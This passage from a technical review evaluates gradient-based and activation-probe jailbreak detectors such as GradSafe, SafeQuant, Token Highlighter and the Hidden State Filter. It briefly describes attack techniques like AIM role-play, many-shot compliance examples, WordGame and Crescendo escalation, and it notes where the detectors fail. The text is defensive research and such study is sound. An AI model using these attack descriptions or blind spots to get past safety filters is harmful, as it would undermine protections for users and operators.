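Training on ToxicChat raised the AUPRC to 0.816. With only 20 percent of the training data, GradSafe-Adapt did about as well as a Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. These gains may not carry over to new attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested GradSafe-Adapt on models that take images as well as text and reports that its performance dropped on some unseen attacks.

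### Slices, references and the reply

Xie and colleagues varied three parts of the method. When they used the whole gradient as a single vector instead of selecting slices, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. Llama Guard's score is almost the same as this lower score, so GradSafe's lead on ToxicChat depends on selecting slices.

GradSafe's performance also depends on the choice of unsafe reference prompts. Xie and colleagues wrote a pool of ten with ChatGPT's help and drew a random pair from it ten times. The mean AUPRC on XSTest was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Llama Guard's 0.889 is about half a standard deviation below that mean, so GradSafe could easily score lower than Llama Guard with a different pair. The default pair scored 0.936, slightly higher than the 0.932 from all ten prompts together. Using more than two prompts is probably better in deployment, since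 five were enough to halve the standard deviation. The choice of safe prompts made almost no difference.

Replacing the reply "Sure" with "I'm sorry" reduced the AUPRC on XSTest only from 0.936 to 0.914, but replacing it with "I" reduced it to 0.687. The reply apparently has to be clearly the start of either an answer or a refusal.

### Harmful requests more than disguises

The questions in XSTest are plainly worded, so they don't test whether GradSafe recognizes a disguised request. ToxicChat contains some jailbreaks, but Xie and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. They also don't test GradSafe on optimized attacks such as GCG or PAIR.

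GradSafe sometimes classifies even plain questions by their subject instead of their intent. Chiniya and colleagues report that it flagged a question about how to whittle a knife, but not the same question from someone who wanted to use the knife to kill his sister.

Disguised requests seem much harder for GradSafe to detect. *SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests on Llama-3, GradSafe caught 35 percent of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*. It caught 14 percent of WordGame prompts, which replace harmful words with innocent ones and have the model work out the originals.

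### Dependence on safety training

Xie and colleagues also ran GradSafe on the pretrained version of Llama-2, which Meta had not trained to refuse anything. The AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. They argue that unsafe prompts produce similar gradients because making an aligned model say "Sure" to an unsafe prompt means undoing its safety training.

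The loss function makes it plausible that harmful prompts produce similar gradients. With respect to the model's scores for the next token, the gradient of −log p("Sure") is p("Sure") − 1 for "Sure" and p(v) for every other token v. Lowering the loss therefore raises the score of "Sure" and lowers the other scores in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. For a harmful request, the most likely alternative to "Sure" is usually the start of a refusal, whether the request is about bombs or bank fraud. A model that has only been pretrained does not usually respond with refusals, so its gradients for harmful prompts would have less in common.

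If this is right, GradSafe may miss jailbreaks that have already made refusal unlikely. The gradient for such a prompt has little refusal probability left to reduce, so it may look like the gradient for a harmless prompt. The detector would then work best on prompts the model was going to refuse anyway. Xie and colleagues don't report results separately for prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

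The comparison with the pretrained model also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because that model also lacks the training that teaches a model to answer questions in a chat format. "Sure" may be an odd continuation for it whatever the prompt. Running GradSafe on a chat model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse would separate the effects of safety training and chat training. Any dependence on safety training may also be specific to gradients, since Kadali and Papalexakis found similar separation between the hidden activations of jailbreak and benign prompts in base models.

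Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and GradSafe's detection at the same time. Running GradSafe on an untouched copy of the model would avoid this, but the operator would have to keep a second model in memory. Xie and colleagues also propose using GradSafe to screen the data customers submit for fine-tuning, which avoids the problem because the screening happens before the weights change.

### SafeQuant

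SafeQuant, which Padakandla and colleagues at Fujitsu developed, also uses the gradient for "Sure" but learns to recognize unsafe gradients from labelled examples. It stacks the gradient matrices from only the last five layers into one matrix. For each neuron, it marks the 200 connections with the largest absolute gradients as 1 and the rest as 0.

This leaves a very large binary matrix. SafeQuant divides its columns into 16 blocks and uses K-means clustering to summarize the rows of each block as 20 typical patterns. The result is a list of about 82,000 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses this list to label the prompt safe or unsafe.

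Padakandla and colleagues report F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They also test a variant that picks connections at random and keeps their gradient values.

| Test set | Model | GradSafe | SafeQuant, random connections | SafeQuant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | Llama-2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | Llama-2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | Llama-3 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
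| WordGame | Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

SafeQuant's large gains over GradSafe on WildJailbreak and WordGame are due more to training data than to gradients. SafeQuant trained on 80 percent of each set and was tested on the remaining 20 percent, while GradSafe had only its few reference prompts. On WildJailbreak, random connections worked almost as well as the largest ones, so the selection method contributed almost nothing. ToxicChat offers a fairer comparison because GradSafe-Adapt also trained on it. SafeQuant's F1 there was 0.85, well above GradSafe-Adapt's 0.725.

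The WordGame score is probably a little optimistic because Padakandla and colleagues chose SafeQuant's settings on that dataset, and accuracy depended heavily on those settings. It was 87 percent with 20 clusters, but 67 percent with 10 and 73 percent with 40. This may be because K-means produces clusters in arbitrary order and the published algorithm doesn't put them in a consistent one, so the same pattern could appear at different positions in the list for different prompts.

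Padakandla and colleagues also held out one category of harm at a time, such as malware, and trained SafeQuant on the others. On WordGame, accuracy on the held-out category ranged from 86 to 97 percent. This is good evidence that SafeQuant can handle new subjects, but it doesn't test new jailbreak techniques, because the held-out prompts still used the WordGame template.

SafeQuant seems to interfere less with ordinary questions than GradSafe does. Llama-3 answered 54.1 percent of MMLU questions correctly with or without SafeQuant. GradSafe lowered the score to 42.6 percent, a loss of about a fifth of the correct answers.

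### Ignoring the sign of the gradient

In *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) keep GradSafe's small set of reference prompts but ignore the signs of the gradients. They argue that cosine similarity misses prompts whose gradients are large for the same parameters as the reference gradients but differ in sign.

Their detector, GradCoo, averages the gradients of two safe and two unsafe prompts into two references. It splits the gradients by model component, such as an attention head or an MLP, normalizes each part by its standard deviation and takes absolute values. For each component, it computes the dot product of the new prompt's gradient with the unsafe reference, sᵤ, and with the safe reference, sₛ. The component's score is

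s = sᵤ / (sᵤ + sₛ)

and GradCoo flags the prompt if the average over all components exceeds a threshold.

With Llama-2 it reached an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, a few points above GradSafe. Six agreeable replies gave between 0.940 and 0.960 on XSTest, so the exact wording matters little. When Yang and colleagues removed the absolute values, the AUPRC dropped to 0.575. They take this as proof that direction is misleading, but the formula only works with positive numbers. With signs restored, sᵤ and sₛ can nearly cancel, and the score then becomes huge or negative for no good reason. GradSafe's 0.936 shows that signed gradients can work well with a suitable formula.

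The method also outperformed asking the model to judge the prompt when tested on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-7B, so the signal isn't limited to Llama-2. Among Qwen-2.5 models, the improvement was 14.3 percentage points at 14 billion parameters but was not significant at 3 billion or fewer.

### Gradient-Controlled Decoding

Gradient-Controlled Decoding, by Chiniya and colleagues at Amazon, scores each prompt twice, once with the reply "Sure" and once with "Sorry", and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It uses ten safe and ten unsafe reference prompts. When it flags a prompt, it starts the model's reply with fixed words such as "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue.

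Chiniya and colleagues say this guarantees that the first token is safe, whatever the sampling settings. The guarantee covers only flagged prompts and doesn't control what the model writes after the opening words. An operator of GradSafe could get a stronger guarantee by returning a canned refusal.

The paper claims 52 percent fewer false positives than GradSafe, but this holds only on XSTest. The published percentages correspond to the following counts:

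| | GradSafe | Gradient-Controlled Decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest: harmless prompts flagged (of 250) | 32 | 15 |
| XSTest: harmful prompts missed (of 200) | 10 | 18 |
| ToxicChat: harmless prompts flagged (of 4,717) | 79 | 129 |
| ToxicChat: toxic prompts missed (of 366) | 123 | 100 |

On each dataset, one kind of error falls and the other rises. Simply moving GradSafe's threshold would have a similar effect. The second reply can't explain the ToxicChat result, because requiring two high scores can only reduce the number of flags. The cause must be the larger set of references, a different choice of slices or new thresholds.

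The source of the thresholds is also unclear. Chiniya and colleagues say the thresholds come from the 20 reference prompts, but their threshold-selection curves are for ToxicChat and XSTest, and the best values differ between the two. If the test sets influenced the thresholds, the results overstate the method's performance.

The detector did worse on ToxicChat with newer models. It flagged about 12 percent of harmless prompts with Llama-2 and 20 to 24 percent with three Qwen3 models. These rates assume a sample of 500 prompts, 182 of them toxic, which fits the percentages for individual models. It flagged, for example, a harmless question about how to get a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. It also caught fewer toxic prompts with the Qwen3 models. The detector scored near 100 percent on AdvBench with every model, but these scores add little because AdvBench contains only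 undisguised harmful requests. Chiniya and colleagues nevertheless cite them as a sign of robustness to adaptive attacks.

*Grad Detect* (2026) later applied the idea of comparing gradients for two opposed replies outside safety, using one reply that answers and one that abstains to detect hallucinations.

### Conversations and ordinary traffic

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, including GradSafe co-inventor Minghong Fang, extended GradSafe to conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). Their version scores each user message, or a sliding window of several, and uses the highest score as the score for the whole conversation. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with 537 human-written jailbreak conversations.

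The result depended heavily on which harmless conversations the test used. With a window of three messages, the AUROC was 0.98 against 183 chats that a language model wrote about topics like cooking and travel, and 0.76 against 2,000 real chats from the WildChat collection. The threshold that worked best on the model-written chats flagged 9 percent of them and 91 percent of the real ones.

Part of this gap comes from conversation length. The generated chats mostly had two user messages, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak templates, so some of the flags were correct. Still, an operator who had tuned the detector on the generated chats would have blocked nearly all users.

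Scoring single messages worked better than scoring a window of messages, with an AUROC of 0.81. Sheta and Masoudi attribute the difference to harmless messages in the window pulling the gradient away from the unsafe reference. At a 10 percent false positive rate, the detector caught about half of the jailbreaks.

GradSafe failed on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. On 149 successful attacks, its AUROC was 0.50 with single messages, no better than chance. With windows of three messages it was 0.31, meaning the attacks tended to score as safer than real harmless conversations. The user's messages may never state the harmful request, and GradSafe doesn't use the model's replies.

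The method also transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 even with a reference built specifically for that model. Scoring the whole conversation at once worked best, which is hard to reconcile with dilution. Qwen2.5-7B has had safety training, so such training evidently isn't sufficient for GradSafe, though it may be necessary. Yang and colleagues did get useful results from the model's gradients on short prompts.

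## Token Highlighter and the search for suspicious words

Token Highlighter scores each token in a prompt using a gradient with respect to the token embeddings, whereas GradSafe uses a gradient with respect to the model's weights to give the whole prompt one score. Token Highlighter then weakens the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens, and the model answers the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues published the method in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in April 2025.

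Token Highlighter treats every prompt this way, harmless or not, and never classifies a prompt as a jailbreak, so it isn't strictly a detector. It can still make attacks fail and offer an explanation of how they work.

### Ranking and weakening tokens

The method starts from the observation that many successful jailbreaks get the model to open its reply by agreeing. It uses the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." as the target y in the affirmation loss, −log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. A token's influence is the length of the gradient at its embedding:

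Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂

One forward and one backward pass give the influence of every token.

The method then sorts the tokens by influence and selects the top fraction α, which is 0.25 in the main experiments. It multiplies the embeddings of these tokens by a factor β, which is 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2. Hu and colleagues call this step soft removal. Deleting the tokens would correspond to a β of 0. Earlier work found that deletion stops attacks but also makes answers to harmless questions considerably worse.

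The example below uses a harmless prompt of eight tokens, with invented influence scores.

| Token | Influence | Embedding multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| time | 1.2 | 1 |
| should | 0.9 | 1 |
| I | 0.7 | 1 |
| water | 1.8 | 1 |
| my | 0.5 | 1 |
| basil | 2.0 | 1 |
| ? | 2.6 | 0.3 |

A quarter of the eight tokens is two, so the method weakens "What" and the question mark. If the embedding of "What" began with 0.40 and −0.20, it would now begin with 0.12 and −0.06. The model can probably still tell what the user wants. With α at 0.5, the method would also weaken "basil" and "water", which might make the answer worse.

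This procedure doesn't compare the scores with a threshold, so the top two tokens would lose most of their strength even if all eight scores were tiny. The attack success rates below are therefore not detection rates, and the method has no false positive rate. It can harm ordinary users only by making their answers worse.

Soft removal, which shrinks a token's embedding, seems to dilute the token more than hide it. Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before attention, so the first attention step receives nearly the same input as it would without the shrinking. But the layer then adds its output to the shrunken vector, so the original token makes up a smaller part of the sum.

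### Results on Vicuna and LLaMA-2

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and applied six jailbreak attacks to each. Four were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. The fifth, AIM, is a handwritten template that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. The sixth, a many-shot attack, begins the prompt with 32 invented exchanges in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests that carry GCG suffixes. Llama Guard 2 classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

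To measure usefulness, they ran the 805 ordinary instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. The win rate is the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. As a control, they also applied soft removal to randomly chosen tokens. These are the results for Vicuna:

| | No defence | Random tokens | Token Highlighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 87% | 49% | 14% |
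| AutoDAN | 89% | 72% | 1% |
| PAIR | 48% | 50% | 27% |
| TAP | 63% | 55% | 38% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 29% | 0% |
| AIM | 85% | 75% | 5% |
| Average attack success | 73.0% | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.8% |

The average attack success rate fell by about four-fifths, while the win rate fell by 7.4 percentage points, or about 60 of the 805 instructions. Semantic Smoothing, which has the model answer many summarized versions of the prompt, let through slightly fewer attacks (13.2 percent), but its win rate was only 30.1 percent. No other defence in the comparison, including Gradient Cuff, stopped as many attacks with so little loss of usefulness.

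Token Highlighter did worst against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are readable text. More than half of the attacks of both kinds that succeeded without the defence still succeeded with it. But the defence stopped nearly all AutoDAN and AIM attacks, whose prompts are also readable, so readability alone doesn't protect an attack.

Llama Guard 2 would classify a reply as safe whether the model refused or wrote about something unrelated. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the safe replies were refusals. Some of the improvement may come from the model no longer being able to interpret the prompt, which still gives some protection but would make the method less attractive for harmless prompts.

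The LLaMA-2 results are much weaker evidence because the model resisted most of the attacks even without a defence. The attack success rate fell from 11.5 percent to 1.8 percent with Token Highlighter and to 3.0 percent with random tokens. The last two figures differ by 7 prompts out of 600. The win rate with random tokens was 77.5 percent, higher than the 76.3 percent with no defence, so differences of about one point are probably noise.

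The wording of the agreeable sentence hardly matters. Attack success rates on Vicuna were 14.3 and 14.5 percent with two other openings, one of them just "Here is".

### How much the ranking contributes

Choosing tokens by gradient instead of at random lowers the attack success rate on Vicuna from 55.0 to 14.2 percent, but it also reduces the model's usefulness more. A fairer comparison would use settings that give both versions about the same win rate, which the results for other settings make roughly possible. Each cell shows Vicuna's average attack success rate, followed by its win rate.

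| Share of tokens weakened | Factor 0.3 | Factor 0.4 | Factor 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 14.2% / 69.8% | 46.3% / 75.1% | 59.7% / 77.2% |
| 50% | 8.0% / 58.8% | 33.5% / 73.3% | 54.5% / 75.7% |
| 75% | 9.7% / 46.4% | 21.0% / 69.1% | 50.7% / 75.6% |

The random control had a win rate of 74.3 percent. With a factor of 0.4, Token Highlighter had one setting slightly above that win rate and one slightly below, with attack success rates of 46.3 and 33.5 percent. At similar usefulness, ranking tokens by influence therefore lowers the attack success rate by roughly 9 to 21 points compared with choosing them at random. That is a real advantage, but much of the 41-point gap arises because weakening influential tokens affects every prompt more strongly.

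The table also shows that the method is sensitive to the factor. With a quarter of the tokens weakened, AIM succeeded 5 percent of the time at a factor of 0.3 and 85 percent at 0.4, the same as with no defence. The factor of 0.5 that Hu and colleagues chose for LLaMA-2 would have left Vicuna with an attack success rate of 59.7 percent. An operator would have to tune the factor for each model, and Hu and colleagues don't mention tuning it on separate prompts. If they tuned it on the test attacks, the 14.2 percent figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

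### Adding a safety reminder

Hu and colleagues also combined the method with the Self-Reminder system prompt. On Vicuna, Self-Reminder alone had an attack success rate of 42.7 percent and a win rate of 68.4 percent. Adding soft removal lowered both, to 36.2 and 65.3 percent with a factor of 0.5 and to 24.8 and 59.9 percent with a factor of 0.4. Both combinations did worse on both measures than Token Highlighter alone at its usual setting, so adding the reminder did not help on Vicuna.

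At a factor of 0.3, the combination let through 2.3 percent of attacks, fewer than Token Highlighter alone did at any setting in the table above, but the win rate fell to 53.6 percent. This setting might suit a service where a harmful answer is far worse than a poor one, but the drop in win rate would be too large for most general chatbots.

Adding mild soft removal made the reminder less effective against PAIR and TAP. PAIR's success rate rose from 16 percent with the reminder alone to 24 percent with a factor of 0.4, and TAP's rose from 18 to 27 percent. With 100 prompts per attack, some of this increase could be chance. The method may also sometimes weaken words that would have helped the model detect the harm.

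### Newer models

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) later tested Token Highlighter on four newer models. The test used only prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without a defence was 100 percent. Token Highlighter reduced it to 76 percent for Mistral-7B, 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 28 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 25 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The average win rate was almost unchanged, at 82.9 percent compared with 83.2.

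These results look much weaker than the earlier ones, but they don't show the best the method can do, because Hu and colleagues had tuned it to let through about as many attacks as a new defence of their own. A smaller factor would probably have stopped more attacks and made the models somewhat less useful. The tuning doesn't explain the differences between models as easily, since Mistral and Gemma had similar win rates with and without the defence but very different attack success rates.

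Hu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why soft removal works. They measured how much attention the model gives to the harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt, relative to the request on its own. During a GCG attack on Gemma, the median of this ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. Stronger soft removal raised the ratio again and lowered the attack success rate. Perhaps weakening the suffix makes the model attend more to the request and refuse it. But the ratio and the success rate both changed as they strengthened the defence, so the experiment doesn't show that one change caused the other.

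### What the highlighted words explain

Hu and colleagues also present Token Highlighter as a way to explain jailbreaks. They show highlights for twelve prompts, three each from GCG, TAP, undisguised AdvBench requests and harmless AlpacaEval questions. In the GCG prompts, every highlighted token was in the optimized suffix. In the TAP prompts, the highlights included role-play, storytelling and instructions to begin with "Sure". In the AdvBench and AlpacaEval prompts, they fell on punctuation and words such as "How", "What" and "Please".

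Three examples are enough to rule out chance for the GCG prompts. Suppose a prompt has 12 request tokens and 20 suffix tokens, and the method highlights 8 of them. If it picked tokens at random, all 8 would land in the suffix only about 1 percent of the time. But three chosen examples can't show how often the pattern holds. They also can't show whether the tokens stand out because they make the attack work or because they are gibberish. Running the method on requests with random, ineffective suffixes would help separate these explanations, but Hu and colleagues don't report such a test.

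Token Highlighter always selects a quarter of the tokens, even in harmless prompts, so a highlight isn't evidence that anything is wrong. A user who sees "How" and a question mark in red, for example, can't tell from them whether the prompt is an attack. The highlights make sense mainly when something else has already indicated a jailbreak.

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit for explaining language models' outputs. The toolkit includes Token Highlighter and can combine token scores into scores for words, phrases and sentences. IBM's demonstration notebook, *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, applies the ranking step to Qwen2.5-7B without soft removal. One of its two prompts is a GCG example from the original Token Highlighter paper, a request for ways to physically harm others.

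The five highest-scoring words all come from the suffix, led by the fragment "componentfinite_.Redase" with a score of 10.2. The sixth is "others", from the request itself, and "Provide" scores higher than several suffix words. "Physical" and "harm" score lowest, at 2.2 and 2.0, so influence doesn't measure how harmful a word is. The notebook doesn't show whether this prompt jailbreaks Qwen2.5, so we can't tell from it whether high scores reflect a successful attack or just strange text.

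The other prompt is a role-play about a warrior who trains recruits. Its highest-scoring sentence, at 0.32, is the request for ways to cause physical harm. The sentence that sets up the role scores 0.21. The request therefore ranks above the disguise, the opposite of the GCG example.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence that influence favours unimportant tokens. Its method, TRACE, looks for planted documents in systems that search a collection of texts before they answer. TRACE finds the most influential words in each retrieved document, ignoring punctuation and common words, and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across several documents. When Chen and colleagues included punctuation, the false positive rate rose from 13.2 to 73.1 percent. Including common words made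 almost no difference. TRACE does give a yes-or-no verdict, but it relies on words recurring across documents, which can't happen with a single jailbreak prompt.

### Why a large gradient doesn't prove a cause

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the best possible direction. Soft removal makes a large change in a fixed direction, towards zero. To a first approximation, it changes the affirmation loss by

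−(1 − β) xᵢ · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at token i. The dot product depends on the angle between the embedding and the gradient, while the influence score depends only on the gradient's length. (This derivation is not in the paper.)

Suppose an embedding has length 1, its gradient has length 2 and β is 0.3. If the two vectors point in opposite directions, soft removal raises the loss by 1.4 and makes the agreeable reply about a quarter as likely. If they point the same way, it lowers the loss by 1.4 and makes the reply about four times as likely, and if they are perpendicular, nothing changes. The influence is 2 in all three cases, so a high score can belong to a word that makes the agreeable reply more likely, one that makes it less likely, or one whose soft removal would barely affect it. The approximation is rough for a change this large, but the score still doesn't distinguish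 between these cases.

To find out what a token does, you have to change it and see what happens. The random control does this for whole groups of tokens. It shows that the influential ones matter more on average, but not that any particular highlighted word was responsible. The toolkit from Wei and colleagues includes a finer test, which alters parts of the prompt in order of their scores and measures how much the output changes. Running it on a large set of jailbreaks would test the explanations far better than a few more coloured examples.

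Some jailbreaks may not contain suspicious words. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines a semantic jailbreak as fluent text with no compact group of tokens whose removal would neutralize it, because the attack lies in the meaning of the whole prompt. The study tested several defences on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources. Erase-and-Check had the same attack success rate however many tokens it deleted from the end of the prompt. The study didn't test Token Highlighter, which can weaken words scattered throughout a prompt and so doesn't need the attack to be in one place. Its results on AIM suggest that this flexibility helps. But if a whole story makes a request seem reasonable, a list of the story's most influential words probably won't explain much.

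### Finding the critical parts of an image

Attacks hidden in images seem better suited to this kind of search. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied visual prompt injection, in which an attacker alters an image to make a model that reads images follow the attacker's instructions. The model converts the image into a sequence of vectors, much like word embeddings. Zhang and colleagues slid a small window along this sequence, replacing the few neighbouring vectors inside it with zeros. The attack still worked at most positions, but its success rate dropped sharply at a few narrow ones. This is direct evidence that the attack depends on a small part of the image, because it comes from changing the input, not from a gradient.

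Testing every position would be slow, so their defence, Gradient Token Masking, uses a gradient to find the critical vectors. A cheap option would be the gradient of the probability of the reply's first word. This fails if the attacker's reply begins with the same word as the normal one. If both start with "I", the gradient mostly reflects the ordinary reasons for saying "I" and reveals little about the attack. Zhang and colleagues instead score image vector eⱼ by

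sⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖₂‖₂

where h₁ is the hidden activation in the last layer from which the model predicts the first word. The score measures how strongly a slight change to the image vector could change the length of this activation. The idea is that the activation may carry information about the rest of the reply that the first word doesn't show.

The score also needs no target sentence. Token Highlighter assumes the attacker wants the model to agree to something, which is reasonable for jailbreaks. But an injected image might make the model print a particular string or leak the user's text, and those replies need not start with "Sure".

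Zhang and colleagues prove that their score ranks the vectors in the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full target reply, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the given image, and their test suggests a more modest benefit. When the first words matched, 30.9 percent of attacks succeeded against masking based on the first word's probability, compared with 24.5 percent against masking based on the hidden activation. These percentages are consistent with a test of 110 cases, in which the difference would be seven cases. When the first words differed, both versions reduced the rate to 0.9 percent.

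In the main tests, the defence set the top 5 percent of image vectors to zero. For one family of attacks, the average success rate fell from 90.5 percent to zero on Qwen2-VL, from 99.1 to 1.6 percent on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.6 to 1.3 percent on LLaVA-1.5. Scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, hardly changed. This masking probably does less damage to images than to text because neighbouring parts of a picture often carry similar information, while a short question may depend on a single word. Zhang and colleagues leave tests against attackers who know about the masking to future work. Such attackers might try to spread the attack more evenly over the image.

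## Linear probes on the activations of a prompt

A linear probe is a much simpler detector than the gradient methods. It reads a hidden activation that the protected model computes anyway while processing the prompt, so it needs no backward pass and no sampled replies. Its score is

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

where h is one token's hidden activation at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1.

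Suppose an activation has only three numbers, the weights are (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and the constant is −0.6. For a prompt with activation (1.0, 0.4, 0.9), the sum is

0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.08

and the sigmoid gives 0.75. For (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), the sum is −0.77 and the score is 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first prompt and passes the second.

The probe is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates the activations it flags from those it passes, so it can't learn a rule such as "flag the prompt if exactly one of two activation values is high". Its score also isn't a reliable probability of an attack. If half the training prompts were malicious, a score of 0.75 overstates the risk where attacks are rare.

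### Finding the weights

Logistic regression fits w and b to labelled prompts by reducing −ln p for the malicious ones and −ln(1 − p) for the benign ones. For the first prompt above, this loss is 0.29 if the prompt is malicious and 1.37 if it is benign. In the benign case, a training step would change the weights so that similar activations score lower.

The difference-of-means method needs no optimization. It subtracts the average activation of benign prompts from that of malicious prompts. Arditi and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to find the refusal direction. If the malicious average were (1.0, 0.4, 0.9) and the benign average were (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), the weights would be (0.8, −0.5, 0.8). A constant of −0.555 puts the boundary halfway between the averages.

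Difference of means ignores how much each entry of the activation varies within a group, so a noisy entry can outweigh more reliable ones. Logistic regression can learn to give noisy entries less weight, but this flexibility makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the training set. An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate 4,097 points in general position even if their labels are random. A probe's accuracy on its own training prompts is therefore almost no evidence of how well it will classify new ones.

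### Which token and which layer

A probe can read the activations at any token, and the choice of token affects what it detects. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the template's last token mainly encode refusal, so a probe there may miss successful jailbreaks. A probe on the last token of the user's text is more likely to detect harm.

Some probes pool several tokens rather than using one. Suppose a 200-token prompt contains a 10-token harmful request. Each token in the request has a weighted sum of 4, and each of the other 190 has a sum of −1. The average is −0.75, which gives a score of 0.32, because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. The maximum is 4, which gives a score of 0.98. But taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any one token can trigger one. If each token had an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the probe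 would flag 63 percent of harmless 1,000-token prompts. The choice of pooling method matters even more for probes that score whole conversations.

The best layer varies between models, so developers usually choose it using labelled prompts. If they choose it using the test prompts, the reported accuracy will be too high, because one of 32 layers may do well on those prompts by luck.

### The Hidden State Filter

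*HSF* (Qian and Sha, 2024) introduces the Hidden State Filter, which shows how fragile such choices can be. The filter joins the final-layer activations of a prompt's last k tokens into one vector and applies logistic regression to it. If the score exceeds 0.5, the model refuses before it generates anything.

For Llama-2-7B, the training set contained 6,000 harmful requests from two safety datasets and 6,000 benign instructions from Databricks' Dolly collection. With k set to 7, the filter has 28,672 weights, more than twice the number of training prompts. To limit overfitting, Qian and Sha used dropout, which ignores random inputs during training. For Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, they also put 750 requests from the harmful and benign sets into jailbreak templates.

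The tests used six attacks based on AdvBench requests, and Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. GCG and AutoDAN also appeared in the earlier tests. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and embeds it in a task such as improving code, and DeepInception asks for a story with several nested scenes. ICA adds invented examples of an assistant complying, and GPTFuzz varies human-written templates.

| Attack | Mistral: no defence | Mistral: filter | Llama-2: no defence | Llama-2: filter |
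| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 38% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 84% | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 67% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| ICA | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 88% | 0% | 30% | 1% |

These attack success rates are very low, and the Llama-2 results are more impressive because Qian and Sha hadn't added jailbreak templates to that training set. However, they don't give a false positive rate at the threshold of 0.5, and they report AUROCs above 0.998 on "safe datasets" without naming them. They also don't mention checking whether any AdvBench requests appeared in the training data.

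The results also depend on a lucky value of k. For Llama-2, these are the attack success rates for each value:

| Tokens (k) | AUROC | ReNeLLM | DeepInception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 23% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.9994 | 21% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9994 | 23% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 21% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 21% | 58% |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 29% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.9999 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 31% | 66% |

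Only k = 7, the setting in the main results, stops both attacks. Reading one token more or less lets through most DeepInception prompts, and there is no obvious reason why seven tokens should be special. The choice of k also matters for Mistral, whose results in the main comparison match those for k = 3. With k = 7, ReNeLLM succeeds 62 percent of the time. An operator without these attacks to test with couldn't have known which k to choose, since the AUROC is almost perfect for all the values.

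Some of the rates are also hard to explain. With k = 8, DeepInception succeeds 66 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent without a filter. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make an attack more successful, and with 100 prompts per attack, the gap is too large to plausibly be chance. The two sets of figures probably come from different conditions.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from their harmfulness signal. They averaged the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions at the last token of the user's text. For a new prompt, Latent Guard computes

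s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

at every layer, where μ₁ is the harmful average and μ₀ the harmless one. It flags the prompt if the mean over all layers is positive, which avoids having to choose a layer. At each layer, the score equals

s = (h / ‖h‖) · (μ₁ / ‖μ₁‖ − μ₀ / ‖μ₀‖)

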